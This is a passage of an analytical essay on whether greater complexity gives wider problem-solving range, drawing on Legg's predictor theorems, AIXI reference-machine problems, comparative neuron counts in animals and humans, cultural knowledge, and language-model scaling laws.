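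One could combine them in a program that follows whichever of the two has made fewer mistakes, preferring the majority vote in a tie. This program learns both sequences, but it gets every symbol wrong on a sequence that begins 100111. Guessing at random doesn't help either. Legg notes that such a predictor does no better than a coin toss if the next symbol is always the one it considers less likely.

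Therefore, no computable predictor is the most general one. For any predictor and a sequence that defeats it, we can build a second predictor that predicts that sequence as long as the data match it, and copies the first predictor once they don't. The second predictor learns everything the first one learns, plus that sequence. The threshold claim is therefore false for this kind of learning, because prediction has no equivalent of computational universality. But adding one peculiar sequence is a tiny gain, and the argument doesn't show how many useful sequences any particular predictor fails to learn.

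### Why a general predictor needs a long description

Legg's main theorem follows in a few more steps. Suppose a predictor p learns every sequence with a description length of up to n bits.

1. The construction above gives a sequence that p cannot learn, and its description length is at most K(p) + c, where c is a small constant.
2. Since p learns every sequence up to n bits, the description length of this one must be more than n.
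3. Therefore K(p) > n − c.

Legg builds a predictor of roughly this length around a single number, h, the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever. To make a guess, the predictor runs all the programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have printed enough symbols. It then uses the first program, in a fixed order, whose output matches the data. In the long run, only the programs that print forever will have printed enough symbols, and the predictor settles on a correct one.

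For n = 1,000, the predictor has to run about 2 × 10³⁰¹ programs. Writing down h takes at most about 1,021 bits, which is most of the predictor's length apart from a fixed part. Those bits only specify how many programs to wait for, so they aren't knowledge about the world in any ordinary sense. No single program can compute h for every n. If one could, one short predictor could learn everything, and the theorem would be false.

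Legg also proved that in any consistent system of axioms, there is a value of n beyond which nobody can prove that a particular program learns every sequence up to n bits. He puts this value at around 1,000 for reasonable choices, which is only 125 bytes. He concluded that developing very general predictors must at some stage become mainly experimental.

### The hard sequences are almost impossible to compute

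Another result in the same paper makes the theorem much less important in practice. Legg describes a short program that, after seeing n symbols, runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each and predicts using the first one whose output matches those symbols. It learns every sequence whose nth symbol can, from some point on, be computed in fewer than 2^n steps.

That limit is about 10³⁰ steps at the hundredth symbol, which would take the largest supercomputers some 40,000 years. The sequences that require a long predictor therefore take too long for anyone to compute in practice. If the processes that people and machines meet in nature can be computed faster than the limit, a short program could in principle learn to predict all of them.

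However, it would need an impractical amount of time, and the flipping argument also applies to time. A predictor that takes a certain number of steps per guess fails on some sequence that takes barely more steps per symbol to produce. A predictor that learns every sequence within some time limit must therefore exceed that limit. In practice, then, a more general predictor needs more computation rather than a longer description. Stored knowledge can reduce that computation, as it does in Levin's search.

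### More description length does not bring more range by itself

Legg's theorem sets a minimum length for a predictor of a given range, but it does not imply that a longer predictor will have a wider range. Eliezer Yudkowsky called an inference of this kind "formally a non-sequitur" in his 2008 post *Complexity and Intelligence*. He was discussing the problem of telling which programs stop, where a program can give the right answer for every machine only up to about its own size. Adding random bits to a program would increase its description length without making it any better at mathematics.

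Yudkowsky also stressed that real programs probably fall far below the limit. The bound allows a 500-state Turing machine to solve the problem for all machines of up to about 500 states, but he wrote that he would be astonished to see one solve it for all machines of up to 50.

His other example is a 400-bit program that simulates a universe in which civilizations arise and study mathematics for trillions of years. The whole universe has a description length of about 400 bits, far less than a single human brain. Nobody has such a program, and it would need practically unlimited computing power. But if one exists, a system could be a much better mathematician than a person despite having a much shorter description.

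The sufficiency claim is therefore false for description length. The degree claim is also false if it means that each added bit increases range. A predictor must still become longer to cover all sequences up to ever higher values of n.

The post *Contra Anton 🏴‍☠️ on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes and rejects an argument that makes a similar mistake in concluding that machines cannot improve themselves. According to the argument, a better predictor must have a longer description, and a program cannot write another program with a longer description than its own, so it cannot write a better predictor. The first premise is wrong, because errors that follow no pattern can give a bad predictor a long description. The second is true, apart from a constant, if the program receives no outside data. Commenters on the post add that a program can take in information by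 observing the world, and that a faster program with the same answers would also be an improvement.

But outside data would not easily help a learner predict Legg's hardest sequences. The learner would need to be given h, or something equivalent, and could not check that the number was right. Yudkowsky makes the same point about a light in the sky that flashes answers to unsolvable problems. A mind could use the answers only if it happened to trust the light from the start.

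### People and machines as predictors

If a computer could in principle simulate how a person guesses, Legg's results apply to people. For any given person, there is a computable sequence on which every guess would be wrong. Its description may be nearly as long as a full description of the person's brain, and producing it would require simulating that brain.

A predictor with a fixed amount of memory fails even on some sequences that end up repeating. It has only finitely many internal states. If each symbol is the opposite of its guess, its current state determines the guess, the symbol that follows and the next state. Eventually a state recurs, and from then on the sequence repeats. A predictor with 10 bits of memory therefore gets every symbol wrong on a sequence that settles into a cycle of at most 1,024 symbols. A brain without pencil and paper would also fail on some repeating sequence,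 though the cycle could be extremely long. With enough memory, the short block-finding program described earlier could learn such a sequence, apart from any irregular opening. The person fails here because of limited memory, which a longer description would not fix.

The theorem implies that humans cannot learn every pattern, but the same limit applies to every computer and to any successor to humans. It does not determine which of two systems learns more.

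A high score over all environments also does not guarantee success in ours. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents that start with substantial knowledge about Earth do better here than AIXI. AIXI would control a self-driving car poorly because it would have to learn about roads and pedestrians from scratch. Evolution has given humans some knowledge of this kind, so human generality may owe a lot to how well the brain fits the problems people meet.

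### The choice of reference machine

Description length depends on the universal machine that runs the programs. Switching machines changes it by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two. This makes little difference for a Solomonoff predictor, because a poor choice of machine adds only a limited number of mistakes.

Leike and Hutter showed that an agent that acts can do far worse. Their construction starts with any computable way of behaving, even doing nothing. They describe an environment that works normally as long as the agent behaves that way but permanently stops giving reward once it deviates. Then they choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program.

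An AIXI based on that machine starts out almost certain that the threat is real. If the ordinary environments have weight ε relative to the threatening one, the agent expects at most ε/(1 + ε) overall from deviating, which is less than ε, because it expects nothing from the threatening environment. So it conforms whenever it expects more than ε from conforming, and never learns that the threat is false. For example, if it earns a point for each correctly predicted bit, it may stick to a rule that gets only a third of the bits right, although random guessing would get half.

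The bad reference machine can run the ordinary machine's programs with few extra bits, about 10 for ε = 1/1,000. Those 10 bits would lead a pure predictor to make a few more mistakes, but they can trap an agent permanently.

The intelligence score has the same weakness. Leike and Hutter call it "entirely subjective" because, with a suitable reference machine, an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest possible score, while an AIXI built for another machine gets almost the lowest.

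Legg and Hutter saw part of the problem in 2007. They suggested allowing only reference machines with few states and symbols, and expected that switching among these would hardly affect highly intelligent agents. They admitted that nobody had found an elegant solution. Leike and Hutter agree that their own bad machines are unnatural, but reply that requiring a short translation to some standard machine only moves the problem to the choice of the standard. Markus Müller tried to avoid any such choice by ranking universal machines by the length of the translations between them, but failed because the ranking never stabilizes.

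Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. One such agent, BayesExp, approaches the best possible average reward whatever the reference machine is, partly by trying actions it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also recommends added exploration, for instance through Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one of its hypotheses at random and acts for a while as if it were true.

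The objection is serious for anyone who wants to rank a person and a machine by a single universal score. Legg's theorem still holds, because changing the reference machine changes only the constant c, and n can be arbitrarily large. But the theorem means little for small n, since a reference machine with a particular predictor built in could give that predictor a one-bit description.

### Weak constraints instead of short descriptions

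Michael Timothy Bennett's *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) goes further and denies that description length explains generalization at all. Bennett argues that length is a property of a description's form, while generalization depends on what a system does. He proposes that a learner should choose the weakest rule that fits its examples, the one that leaves the most possibilities open.

Bennett treats a rule as a set of commitments drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Its weakness is the number of consistent sets that contain all those commitments. For example, a vocabulary might have six facts, where A, B, C, D and E can all hold together but F excludes the other five. A rule committed only to F has length one, and its weakness is 1 because no other fact can hold with F. A rule committed to A and B is longer but also weaker. Each of C, D and E may or may not hold, so its weakness is 2³ = 8.

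If the vocabulary contained every possible fact, each rule would have an equivalent of length one, and length would be uninformative. Bennett thinks short rules generalize well in practice because shortness and generality have a common cause. Engineers and natural selection favor versatile systems, and when space is limited, they give the most versatile rules short forms. He compares this to the link between riding in an ambulance and dying, which exists because serious injury makes both more likely.

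Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, reports that in earlier experiments on binary arithmetic, choosing weak rules instead of short ones improved the rate of generalization by 110 to 500 percent. Bennett also says that a learner can pursue weakness and simplicity together. Binary arithmetic is a narrow test, and the result may not carry over to the mix of problems that people face.

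His proof that weakness is the best guide also assumes that every task in the vocabulary is equally likely. Bennett defends this assumption by arguing that the environment favors no goal over another. But people and machines do not meet an even sample of all possible tasks, and if the world has regularities, a preference for short explanations may work better. In response to the "no free lunch" theorems, Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, had already argued for a universal preference of this kind, which lets one algorithm do well on all problems with compressible structure. Bennett could reply that what counts as compressible depends on the reference machine.

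Simplicity can also be a property of the whole set of rules that a learner considers, and *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) defends simplicity in this sense. A set is simple if it cannot fit every possible labeling of a large number of examples, and only simple sets come with a guarantee that some method will learn reliably. A sequel with the same title (2026) extends the defense to large collections of such sets, where the learner must trade simplicity against fit. This argument doesn't depend on short descriptions, so Bennett's objection to short forms doesn't apply to it.

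*Why the Third Axis Is Freedom* (Bennett, 2026) renames weakness "freedom" because people hated the old name. Its new experiments use neural networks that produce several candidate outputs for each example and learn only from the closest one. In 29 of 30 cases, choosing among the trained networks by freedom gave better results than choosing by the usual check on held-out examples. The freedom method also used unlabeled inputs from the broader task, which may explain some of its advantage. Still, testing the idea on neural networks rather than binary arithmetic makes it harder to dismiss.

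Bennett's argument is about which rule a learner should choose, while Legg's theorem sets a minimum length for the learner itself. A predictor with a very long description could still choose the weakest rule every time. But if Bennett is right, builders who want a more general machine should look at how much its rules leave open, and a longer or shorter description would be only a side effect.

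## Animal and human brains: whether more neurons mean a wider range of problems

Unlike Legg's predictors, brains have limited time and memory. They have also evolved in many sizes, from about a million neurons in a honeybee to 257 billion in an African elephant, so they provide a test of whether having more components lets a system solve a wider range of problems.

The psychologists Cantlon and Piantadosi argue in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024) that humans became more versatile than other animals because their brains can store more information and pass more of it between memory, attention and learning in a given time. A chimpanzee has the same basic abilities but can apply them to fewer things at once.

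### One general change instead of a special faculty

Most competing theories attribute human intelligence to a single faculty that only humans have, such as grammar, insight into other minds, or the ability to compare one relation with another. Cantlon and Piantadosi call these faculties silver bullets. They object that a faculty for grammar would not explain why people are also good at mathematics and toolmaking. Researchers have also proposed many different faculties, which cannot all be the single cause. A theory with a separate adaptation for each skill would avoid the problem, but it could fit almost any evidence.

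They propose that a small change in how long a fetus produces neurons for the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, could improve every mental ability together. Genes determine the length of this period, which is longer in humans than in other primates.

Three predictions follow. Other animals should partly succeed at tasks that supposedly require a uniquely human faculty. Species should differ measurably even on very simple tests of learning and memory. And a small increase in capacity should sometimes produce a new kind of ability.

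There is plenty of evidence that animals can partly succeed at tasks on which children get further. Some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned one- or two-stage solutions to a puzzle box by watching, but only children aged three and four learned a three-stage solution. In another project, a child and a bonobo had similar language training from the age of three months. Over nine months of testing, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 morphemes (the smallest meaningful units of speech), while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15.

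The bonobo understood much more language than it produced. It could tell a request to put water in the coke from a request to put coke in the water, which requires attention to word order. But it had trouble with "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly." Cantlon and Piantadosi conclude that the bonobo was limited by how many things it had to keep in mind, not by a missing faculty for grammar. This is plausible, but it rests on one animal.

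### Learning and memory across species

Evidence on the second prediction comes from the odd-one-out task, in which an animal sees three wooden objects on a board and finds food by tipping over the one that differs from the other two. Cats and raccoons still performed at chance after 4,800 trials.

| Test | Other animals | People |
|---|---|---|
| Odd one out: trials needed for 90 percent accuracy | Monkeys 3,508, chimpanzees 2,208 | Ages three to five 203, age six 96 |
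| Telling sequences apart: trials needed for 90 percent accuracy | Macaques 400 | 30 |
| Repeating a series of tapped locations: longest series above chance | Baboons 4 | 6 |
| Finding matching pairs of cards: number of cards tracked | Chimpanzees and macaques, fewer than 4 | 12 |

The younger children needed about one eleventh as many trials as the chimpanzees. The article gives this as one fifth, which doesn't match its own figures. A review of 108 experiments on 14 species found a similar gap for sequences. Rats needed thousands of trials to tell two three-item sequences apart at better than 50 percent, whereas people were almost perfect after ten.

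Long-term memory differs too. People can learn more than 2,500 new pictures in a five-hour experiment, but baboons took three to five years to learn between 3,500 and 5,000.

Some of these comparisons favor people for reasons other than capacity. Children have usually had experience with games and instructions, and adults can name each item in a sequence. Practice also affects the results. After a year of training, chimpanzees could remember the positions of five briefly flashed numerals about as well as people, although with six numerals they scored 65 percent and people scored 80.

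The size of the human advantage also varies, from eleven times faster on one task to two extra items on another. A single capacity could produce such different gaps, but the theory has no formula for predicting the size of each gap. Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that capacity is hard to measure directly. For now, the evidence for a ranking of species is stronger than the evidence for the claim that a single capacity explains it.

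Most of these tests measure learning efficiency rather than generality. A species that learns ten times faster than another might still learn only the same things. The third prediction matters most here because it is meant to explain how greater capacity could widen the range of problems a species can solve.

### How more memory could make new rules learnable

The repetition of AB first shows in ABAB, so a learner who can remember only three items at a time will miss it.

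Cantlon and Piantadosi make this precise with a computer model that searches for a short program to reproduce a sequence. The model can combine a few built-in operations, such as pairing two items or repeating a block. If the shortest program is shorter than the sequence, the model has found a pattern and can extend it; otherwise, it can only memorize the sequence. The length of the shortest program is the description length from the earlier sections, applied here to very short strings.

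Their example is the sequence abbabbabb. One program for it pairs b with b, pairs a with the result, and repeats the whole block three times. A rough way to compare lengths is to count every operation, letter and number in the program as one unit:

| Sequence | Items to remember | Units in the program |
|---|---|---|
| abb | 3 | 5 |
| abbabb | 6 | 7 |
| abbabbabb | 9 | 7 |
| abbabbabbabb | 12 | 7 |

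Here the program helps only from the third repetition onward. A learner who can hold six items gains nothing from it, but one with 50% more memory, who can hold nine, gains a rule that works for sequences of any length.

When Cantlon and Piantadosi ran their model on every possible short sequence, patterns generally became detectable once memory held more than four or five items. They connect this to analogies such as "a dog is to a wolf as a cat is to a cougar", which require keeping four animals in mind.

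The exact number should not carry much weight because it depends on which operations the model has built in, just as description length depends on the reference machine, especially for short strings. The evidence from children is also inconsistent. Cantlon and Piantadosi think children begin to handle four-item rules between ages three and five, but a timetable they cite places relations of this complexity at age eleven.

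A learner with a small memory can still find some patterns. The predictor in the previous section that always guesses the opposite of the last symbol predicts ABAB perfectly while remembering only one symbol. An animal could gradually learn this habit from B repeatedly following A, without ever holding four items in mind. The model therefore shows only that a small memory prevents a learner from finding an explicit rule in a remembered sample.

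Cantlon and Piantadosi also appeal to a theorem about computers. If a machine's memory grows more slowly than log(log n), where n is the length of the input, it can recognize only patterns that a machine with a fixed amount of memory could recognize. For example, it cannot check whether a run of a's is followed by an equally long run of b's if the runs can be any length. Machines with more memory can recognize richer patterns.

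But this theorem does not separate people from apes. Both have brains of fixed size, so both are below the limit for long enough inputs. A person can check longer runs than an ape, but that is a difference in degree. With pencil and paper, a person can check much longer runs.

The best evidence for the third prediction comes from people whose capacity is low or overloaded. Adults who must remember something else while solving analogies start to match objects by appearance instead of by their relations, as young children do. At around age five, children usually pass the false-belief test, which requires them to see that another person believes something untrue. Their scores on reasoning tasks that don't involve other minds account for 80 percent of the age-related differences on this test. Both findings suggest that seemingly separate abilities depend on a shared resource, although the second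 is only a correlation.

The theory thus combines the degree claim with thresholds, since new kinds of rule become available at certain levels of memory. It gives no reason to think humans have reached the last of these levels, and Cantlon and Piantadosi expect that some rules are too long or complicated for people to grasp.

### Brain volume and self-control in 36 species

The largest comparison of species measured self-control, which is simpler than rule learning. *The evolution of self-control* (MacLean et al., 2014) tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks. In one, an animal learned that food was always in the same place, then watched a researcher move it and had to search in the new place. In the other, an animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder, then had to do the same with a transparent cylinder instead of reaching straight for the visible food.

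Absolute brain volume predicted success better than brain volume adjusted for body size. Among primates, species with more varied diets also did better, while the size of their social groups made little difference.

These results fit the capacity theory, but they are limited evidence about general intelligence. *The comparative science of "self-control"* objects that the tasks measure only one form of inhibition. Giving up a small reward now for a larger one later is much more demanding than holding back a movement. Even a perfect score on both tasks would show competence at only two kinds of problem.

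The link with brain volume seen across 36 species may also be limited to monkeys and apes. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals or birds* (2025) reports that only monkeys and apes did better than chance on the moved-food task, and that scores rose with brain size only among them. However, the groups that failed included only six species of lemurs and similar primates, three of birds and one of rodents.

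Volume might work best within monkeys and apes because it closely tracks their number of neurons. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* (Magielse, Heuer and colleagues, 2022) points out that primate brains grow almost in proportion to their number of neurons, while in rodents brain size grows much faster than neuron number. A large brain therefore implies many neurons only if the animals being compared have similarly built brains.

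### Crows and honeybees

Birds pack their neurons tightly. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, found that these birds matched great apes on the cylinder task. A raven's brain weighs about 15 grams and a chimpanzee's about 400. Brain size still predicted scores among the birds themselves, as Chappell (2016) notes in *Bird brains*, but it may not be the best predictor across distant groups of animals, according to *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?*

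Cantlon and Piantadosi say crows support their theory because crows' brains have a density of neurons similar to that of primates' brains, which removes some of the difficulty. In 2016, Olkowicz and colleagues counted about 1.2 billion neurons in the raven's pallium, the bird counterpart of the cortex. That is as many as some monkeys have, but only about a seventh of the number in a gorilla's cortex. Either the number of neurons matters less than the theory suggests, or the cylinder task is too easy to separate a raven from an ape. The second explanation is quite likely, since the animal only has to suppress one reach.

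Honeybees are a more extreme case, since a human brain has nearly 90,000 times as many neurons as a bee's. Giurfa and colleagues reported in 2001 that bees could learn to choose whichever of two stimuli matched one they had just encountered. They also found that the bees could apply this rule to new stimuli, even when trained on smells and tested on colors.

A bee can solve this task by comparing two things at a time, so its success is consistent with the idea that more complicated rules need more memory. It also shows that a tiny nervous system can learn an abstract rule and apply it beyond the examples it was trained on. Having few neurons may limit how many rules an animal can learn and how complicated they can be, but it does not confine the animal to fixed responses.

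### Elephants and whales

Elephants have more neurons than humans but do not solve a wider range of problems, so the total number of neurons cannot alone determine that range. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) dissolved the brain tissue of one African elephant, stained the cell nuclei and counted samples. They found about three times as many neurons as in a human brain, but 97.5 percent of the elephant's neurons were in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement. The elephant's cortex was twice as heavy as a human's but had about a third as many neurons.

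| Animal | Brain weight | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | About 1.4 kg | 86 billion | About 16 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 57 billion | 3.2 billion (older count: 12.8 billion) |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 3.1 to 4.6 kg | No count | 37.2 billion (rival prediction: about 3 billion) |

Herculano-Houzel and colleagues conclude that cognitive ability correlates with the number of neurons in the cortex, not the number in the whole brain. This is reasonable, but it is a retreat from Herculano-Houzel's earlier proposal that ability follows the combined number in the cortex and the cerebellum. By that measure, elephants would rank far above humans.

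Excluding the cerebellum from neuron counts needs a better justification than that elephants would otherwise rank first. The human cerebellum contains about 80 percent of our neurons, and Magielse and colleagues review evidence that it contributes to working memory, decision-making and understanding other people. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that the elephant's extra cerebellar neurons may process signals from the trunk or very low-pitched calls. If so, the relevant number is how many neurons are available for many different problems, which anatomists cannot determine directly from a count.

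Pilot whales are a harder case because they apparently have more neurons in the cortex than humans do. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) examined ten long-finned pilot whales and estimated an average of 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex. This is almost twice the human number obtained by the same kind of method. The researchers concluded that the number of cortical neurons does not explain human superiority, at least over whales.

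That count is now in serious doubt. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, used the tissue-dissolving method on half of a minke whale's brain and doubled the result. They got 3.2 billion cortical neurons, whereas an earlier team had estimated 12.8 billion for the same species. Members of the same research group as the 2025 paper had predicted only about 3 billion for the pilot whale, based on related land mammals such as pigs and antelopes.

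The two groups sample brains very differently. Mortensen and colleagues examined thin sections under a microscope and counted an average of 198 neurons per whale, so each counted cell stands for nearly 190 million in the final estimate, but they calculated a sampling error of only about 8 percent. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues processed an entire half of the brain, dividing the cortex into 148 blocks and sampling each one. They suspect that the older studies sampled too little tissue.

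The newer method looks more reliable for brains this uneven, but its count comes from one animal of another species. Herculano-Houzel, a coauthor, has also long defended the hypothesis in question, though the team openly acknowledges that the older pilot whale counts would refute it if they were correct. Counting the neurons in pilot whale brains with the newer method would settle most of the dispute.

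### Differences between people

Cantlon and Piantadosi make no claim about differences between people, which they suggest may have different causes from differences between species. Leaving these out helps their argument, because brain size explains little of the difference in intelligence between people. Magielse and colleagues say only that brain size and intelligence "may or may not" be correlated, and cite studies on both sides. A 2015 meta-analysis by Pietschnig and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.24, which means brain size accounts for roughly 6 percent of the variance in people's test scores.

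The exemption is harder to accept because people vary widely in how many neurons they have in the cortex, according to three studies reviewed in *The uniqueness of the human brain*. In one of them, the counts ranged from 10 to 25 billion. The average human cortex has about twice as many neurons as a gorilla's, so some people apparently differ from each other in neuron count by more than the average person differs from a gorilla.

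Counting errors probably account for part of this spread, but nobody thinks people at the lower end can solve only the problems a gorilla can. The number of neurons can at most set a broad limit on what a brain of a given design can do, and the rest must depend on the design.

### What counts as a component

Neurons are not interchangeable. *Of mice and men* by Kanari, Shi and colleagues (2025) compares simulated pieces of human and mouse cortex built from reconstructions of real cells. Human neurons are much farther apart, with about 25,700 per cubic millimeter in the region studied, compared with about 137,600 in mice.

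The human network was nevertheless more intricate. The researchers looked for groups of neurons that all connect to one another, with signals flowing in one overall direction. The largest groups had 13 neurons in the human network and 10 in the mouse network, and the human network had about three times as many groups in total.

To find out why, they built a hybrid with human spacing and mouse dendrites, the branches on which neurons receive signals, stretched to human length. Among pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, the number of groups fell almost to the mouse level. Human dendrites branch more densely near the cell body than mouse dendrites do, and the difference came from this shape, not from the number or size of the cells.

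The simulation has limits. Kanari and colleagues chose the connections between cells at random from the places where branches nearly touched, because nobody has a full wiring diagram. They also compared humans only with mice, so the result cannot explain how we differ from chimpanzees. And a more intricate network is not necessarily better at solving problems.

Still, the density figures fit poorly with Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory, which describes the biological side of greater capacity as "increased cortical density." A mouse's cortex is denser in neurons than a human's. The total number of cortical neurons fits the theory better, and they could count the shape of neurons as capacity too. But each addition weakens the theory, because if anything that makes a brain more versatile counts as capacity, the claim that capacity explains versatility can't be wrong.

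Adding more components may also stop helping at some point. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, argues that a brain reaches its maximum processing capacity at about 3,500 cubic centimeters, two to three times the volume of ours. In larger primate brains, connections take up a greater share of the volume and signals have farther to travel. White matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, makes up 9 percent of a pygmy marmoset's brain and about 35 percent of a human's, and it would make up about half of a 3,000-cubic-centimeter brain.

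If Hofman is right, the degree claim is false for brains above a certain size, at least if complexity means the number of components. But this limit comes from the speed and bulk of nerve fibers, so it wouldn't apply to a machine with faster or thinner connections. Such a machine would have its own limits.

### A difference in kind

In *Darwin's mistake* (2008), the psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argue that human minds differ from ape minds in more than size. In their view, many animals notice relations they can perceive, such as one object being larger than another, but only humans reason about relations between relations. For example, a person can see that a dog is to a doghouse as a bird is to a birdhouse, although the two pairs don't look alike.

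Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli explain many animal successes in simpler terms. Pigeons and baboons can learn to tell a display of sixteen identical pictures from a display of sixteen different ones, which looks like a grasp of "same" and "different." But they do much worse when the display contains only two pictures. This result is hard to explain by limited memory, because two pictures are easier to remember than sixteen. Penn and his colleagues infer that the animals respond to how varied the display looks.

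Some evidence also supports Cantlon and Piantadosi. Chimpanzees that had learned tokens for "same" and "different" succeeded at comparing relations, and crows and monkeys managed simple versions of the task without tokens. If an ape brain lacked the necessary mechanism altogether, a plastic token should not supply it. Those who think humans differ in kind can reply that the tokens change the task, because a chimpanzee that has labeled each pair only has to check whether the two labels match.

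Both sides agree that people can do things that apes cannot. Cantlon and Piantadosi even write that "differences in degree yield differences in kind." They disagree about the cause, which matters for the sufficiency claim. If Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli are right, a chimpanzee with three times as many cortical neurons would learn faster but still not understand analogies, whereas it might understand them if Cantlon and Piantadosi are right. Nobody can run that experiment, and the existing results do not rule out that evolution both enlarged the brain and changed how it works.

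### Whether the problem-solver is a brain or a society

Others doubt that individual brains explain the range of problems humans can solve. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe their success mainly to knowledge built up over generations. Each generation copies what worked and adds a little, until the result is far beyond what any one person could invent.

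One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who starved in 1861 in a part of central Australia where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers ate nardoo, a local fern that contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha knew how to prepare it safely, but Burke and Wills, who also had human brains, did not work out the method in time.

A comparison of children with apes supports the same conclusion. Herrmann and colleagues (2007) found that children aged two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on tests of space, quantity and cause, but solved about twice as many problems that involved learning from others or understanding them. On this evidence, toddlers' main advantage over chimpanzees is in acquiring what other people know.

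Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that copying is itself demanding, because the learner has to follow a demonstration at someone else's pace. They add that apes do not reach the level of a human child even when people give them more direct teaching. This shows that culture needs a suitable brain. They regard their theory as compatible with some versions of the cultural account.

But a suitable brain is clearly not enough to explain the range of problems humans can now solve. Human brains have had about their modern size, and roughly the same number of components, for at least 100,000 years, and in that time people have gone from stone tools to vaccines and submarines. That growth came from stored knowledge. A recipe for nardoo, for example, reduces the search needed to work out how to prepare it, just as having some of the correct bits reduces the search in Levin's method.

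The cultural account changes the comparison between humans and machines. Suppose there are 100 kinds of problem at some fixed difficulty, and each human expert can solve five of them. Twenty experts with different specialties could solve all 100. A machine that solves 40 kinds is eight times as general as any of the experts, but far less general than the group. So a machine broad enough to overtake any single person would still have to match the best specialists in every field to overtake humanity.

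The premise that human brains are the most complex problem-solvers also needs rewording. If the human problem-solver is a society, it has around 7 × 10²⁰ neurons, counting everyone alive, rather than the 86 billion in one brain. That figure overstates a society's power, because people exchange information slowly. Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019 that speech carries about 39 bits per second in a range of languages. Cantlon and Piantadosi define capacity partly by how much information passes between subsystems, and by that standard a society has a vast memory but very poor connections. On problems that require combining twenty specialties, a single system that held them all could have an advantage over twenty experts who together knew just as much.

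A fair comparison must also treat culture the same way on both sides. A machine that has learned from the world's libraries gets part of its range from the society that wrote the books. If it competes with a person who has no books, colleagues or tools, the test measures access to accumulated knowledge as much as general intelligence. But if people can use everything society has produced, they can also use the machine being tested. They could then solve every problem the machine can, so the machine could never be more general.

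## Language models: what growth in size has and has not added

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Engineers routinely build the same model at several sizes, whereas nobody can build a chimpanzee with three times as many cortical neurons. Because models of different sizes can share a design and take the same tests, they are the nearest thing to an experiment on the degree claim. Meta, for example, released eight text-only Llama 3 models in 2024, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, calls them a natural experiment, because they all appeared within eight months and methods probably improved little in that time.

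### What engineers can count

A language model's component count is its number of parameters. Its training data is the text it learns from, measured in tokens. Its training computation is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, roughly six per parameter for every token. DeepMind's Chinchilla (2022) has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations.

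A model's description length is harder to measure, but the size of its parameter file sets an upper limit. At 16 bits each, Chinchilla's parameters take up 1.1 trillion bits. The true figure is probably lower, since engineers can often round parameters to 4 bits with little loss in performance.

Models also use computation when they answer, and since late 2024 the amount has varied enormously because "reasoning" models write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering.

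### The scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as parameters, data and computation increase. The network's proportions, such as depth and width, mattered little if the total number of parameters stayed the same.

Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to the errors of over 400 models. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and learned from 5 to 500 billion tokens, according to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026). The formula is

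L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the average error per token. For each token, the error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.
- E is the error that would remain for a perfect predictor, because writers can continue most sentences in several ways. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it at 1.69.
- A/N^α is the extra error from having too few parameters, N. With their values, A = 406.4 and α = 0.34, halving this term takes about 8 times as many parameters.
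- B/D^β is the extra error from having too little data, D. With B = 410.7 and β = 0.28, halving it takes about 12 times as much text.

The formula has no critical size, which fits the degree claim better than the threshold claim. Its floor, E, limits how well a system can predict what people will write next, not which problems it can solve.

A model could also lower its average error without widening its range, by getting better at common kinds of text while learning nothing about rare ones. Researchers have to test models on many different tasks to find out whether their range grows.

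### Scores that rise together

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The average correlation between tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and a single general factor accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences in people's scores. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for the same pattern in language models. They took 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, removed near-duplicates, and compared the remaining 591 on 12 tests of reasoning, reading, mathematics and specialist knowledge.

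The pattern was stronger than in people. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the average correlation was 0.73 and that one general factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the differences. Models with more parameters scored higher on this factor, but each further increase added less. Ilić and Gignac conclude that characteristics other than size must matter too, but leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or only learned achievement.

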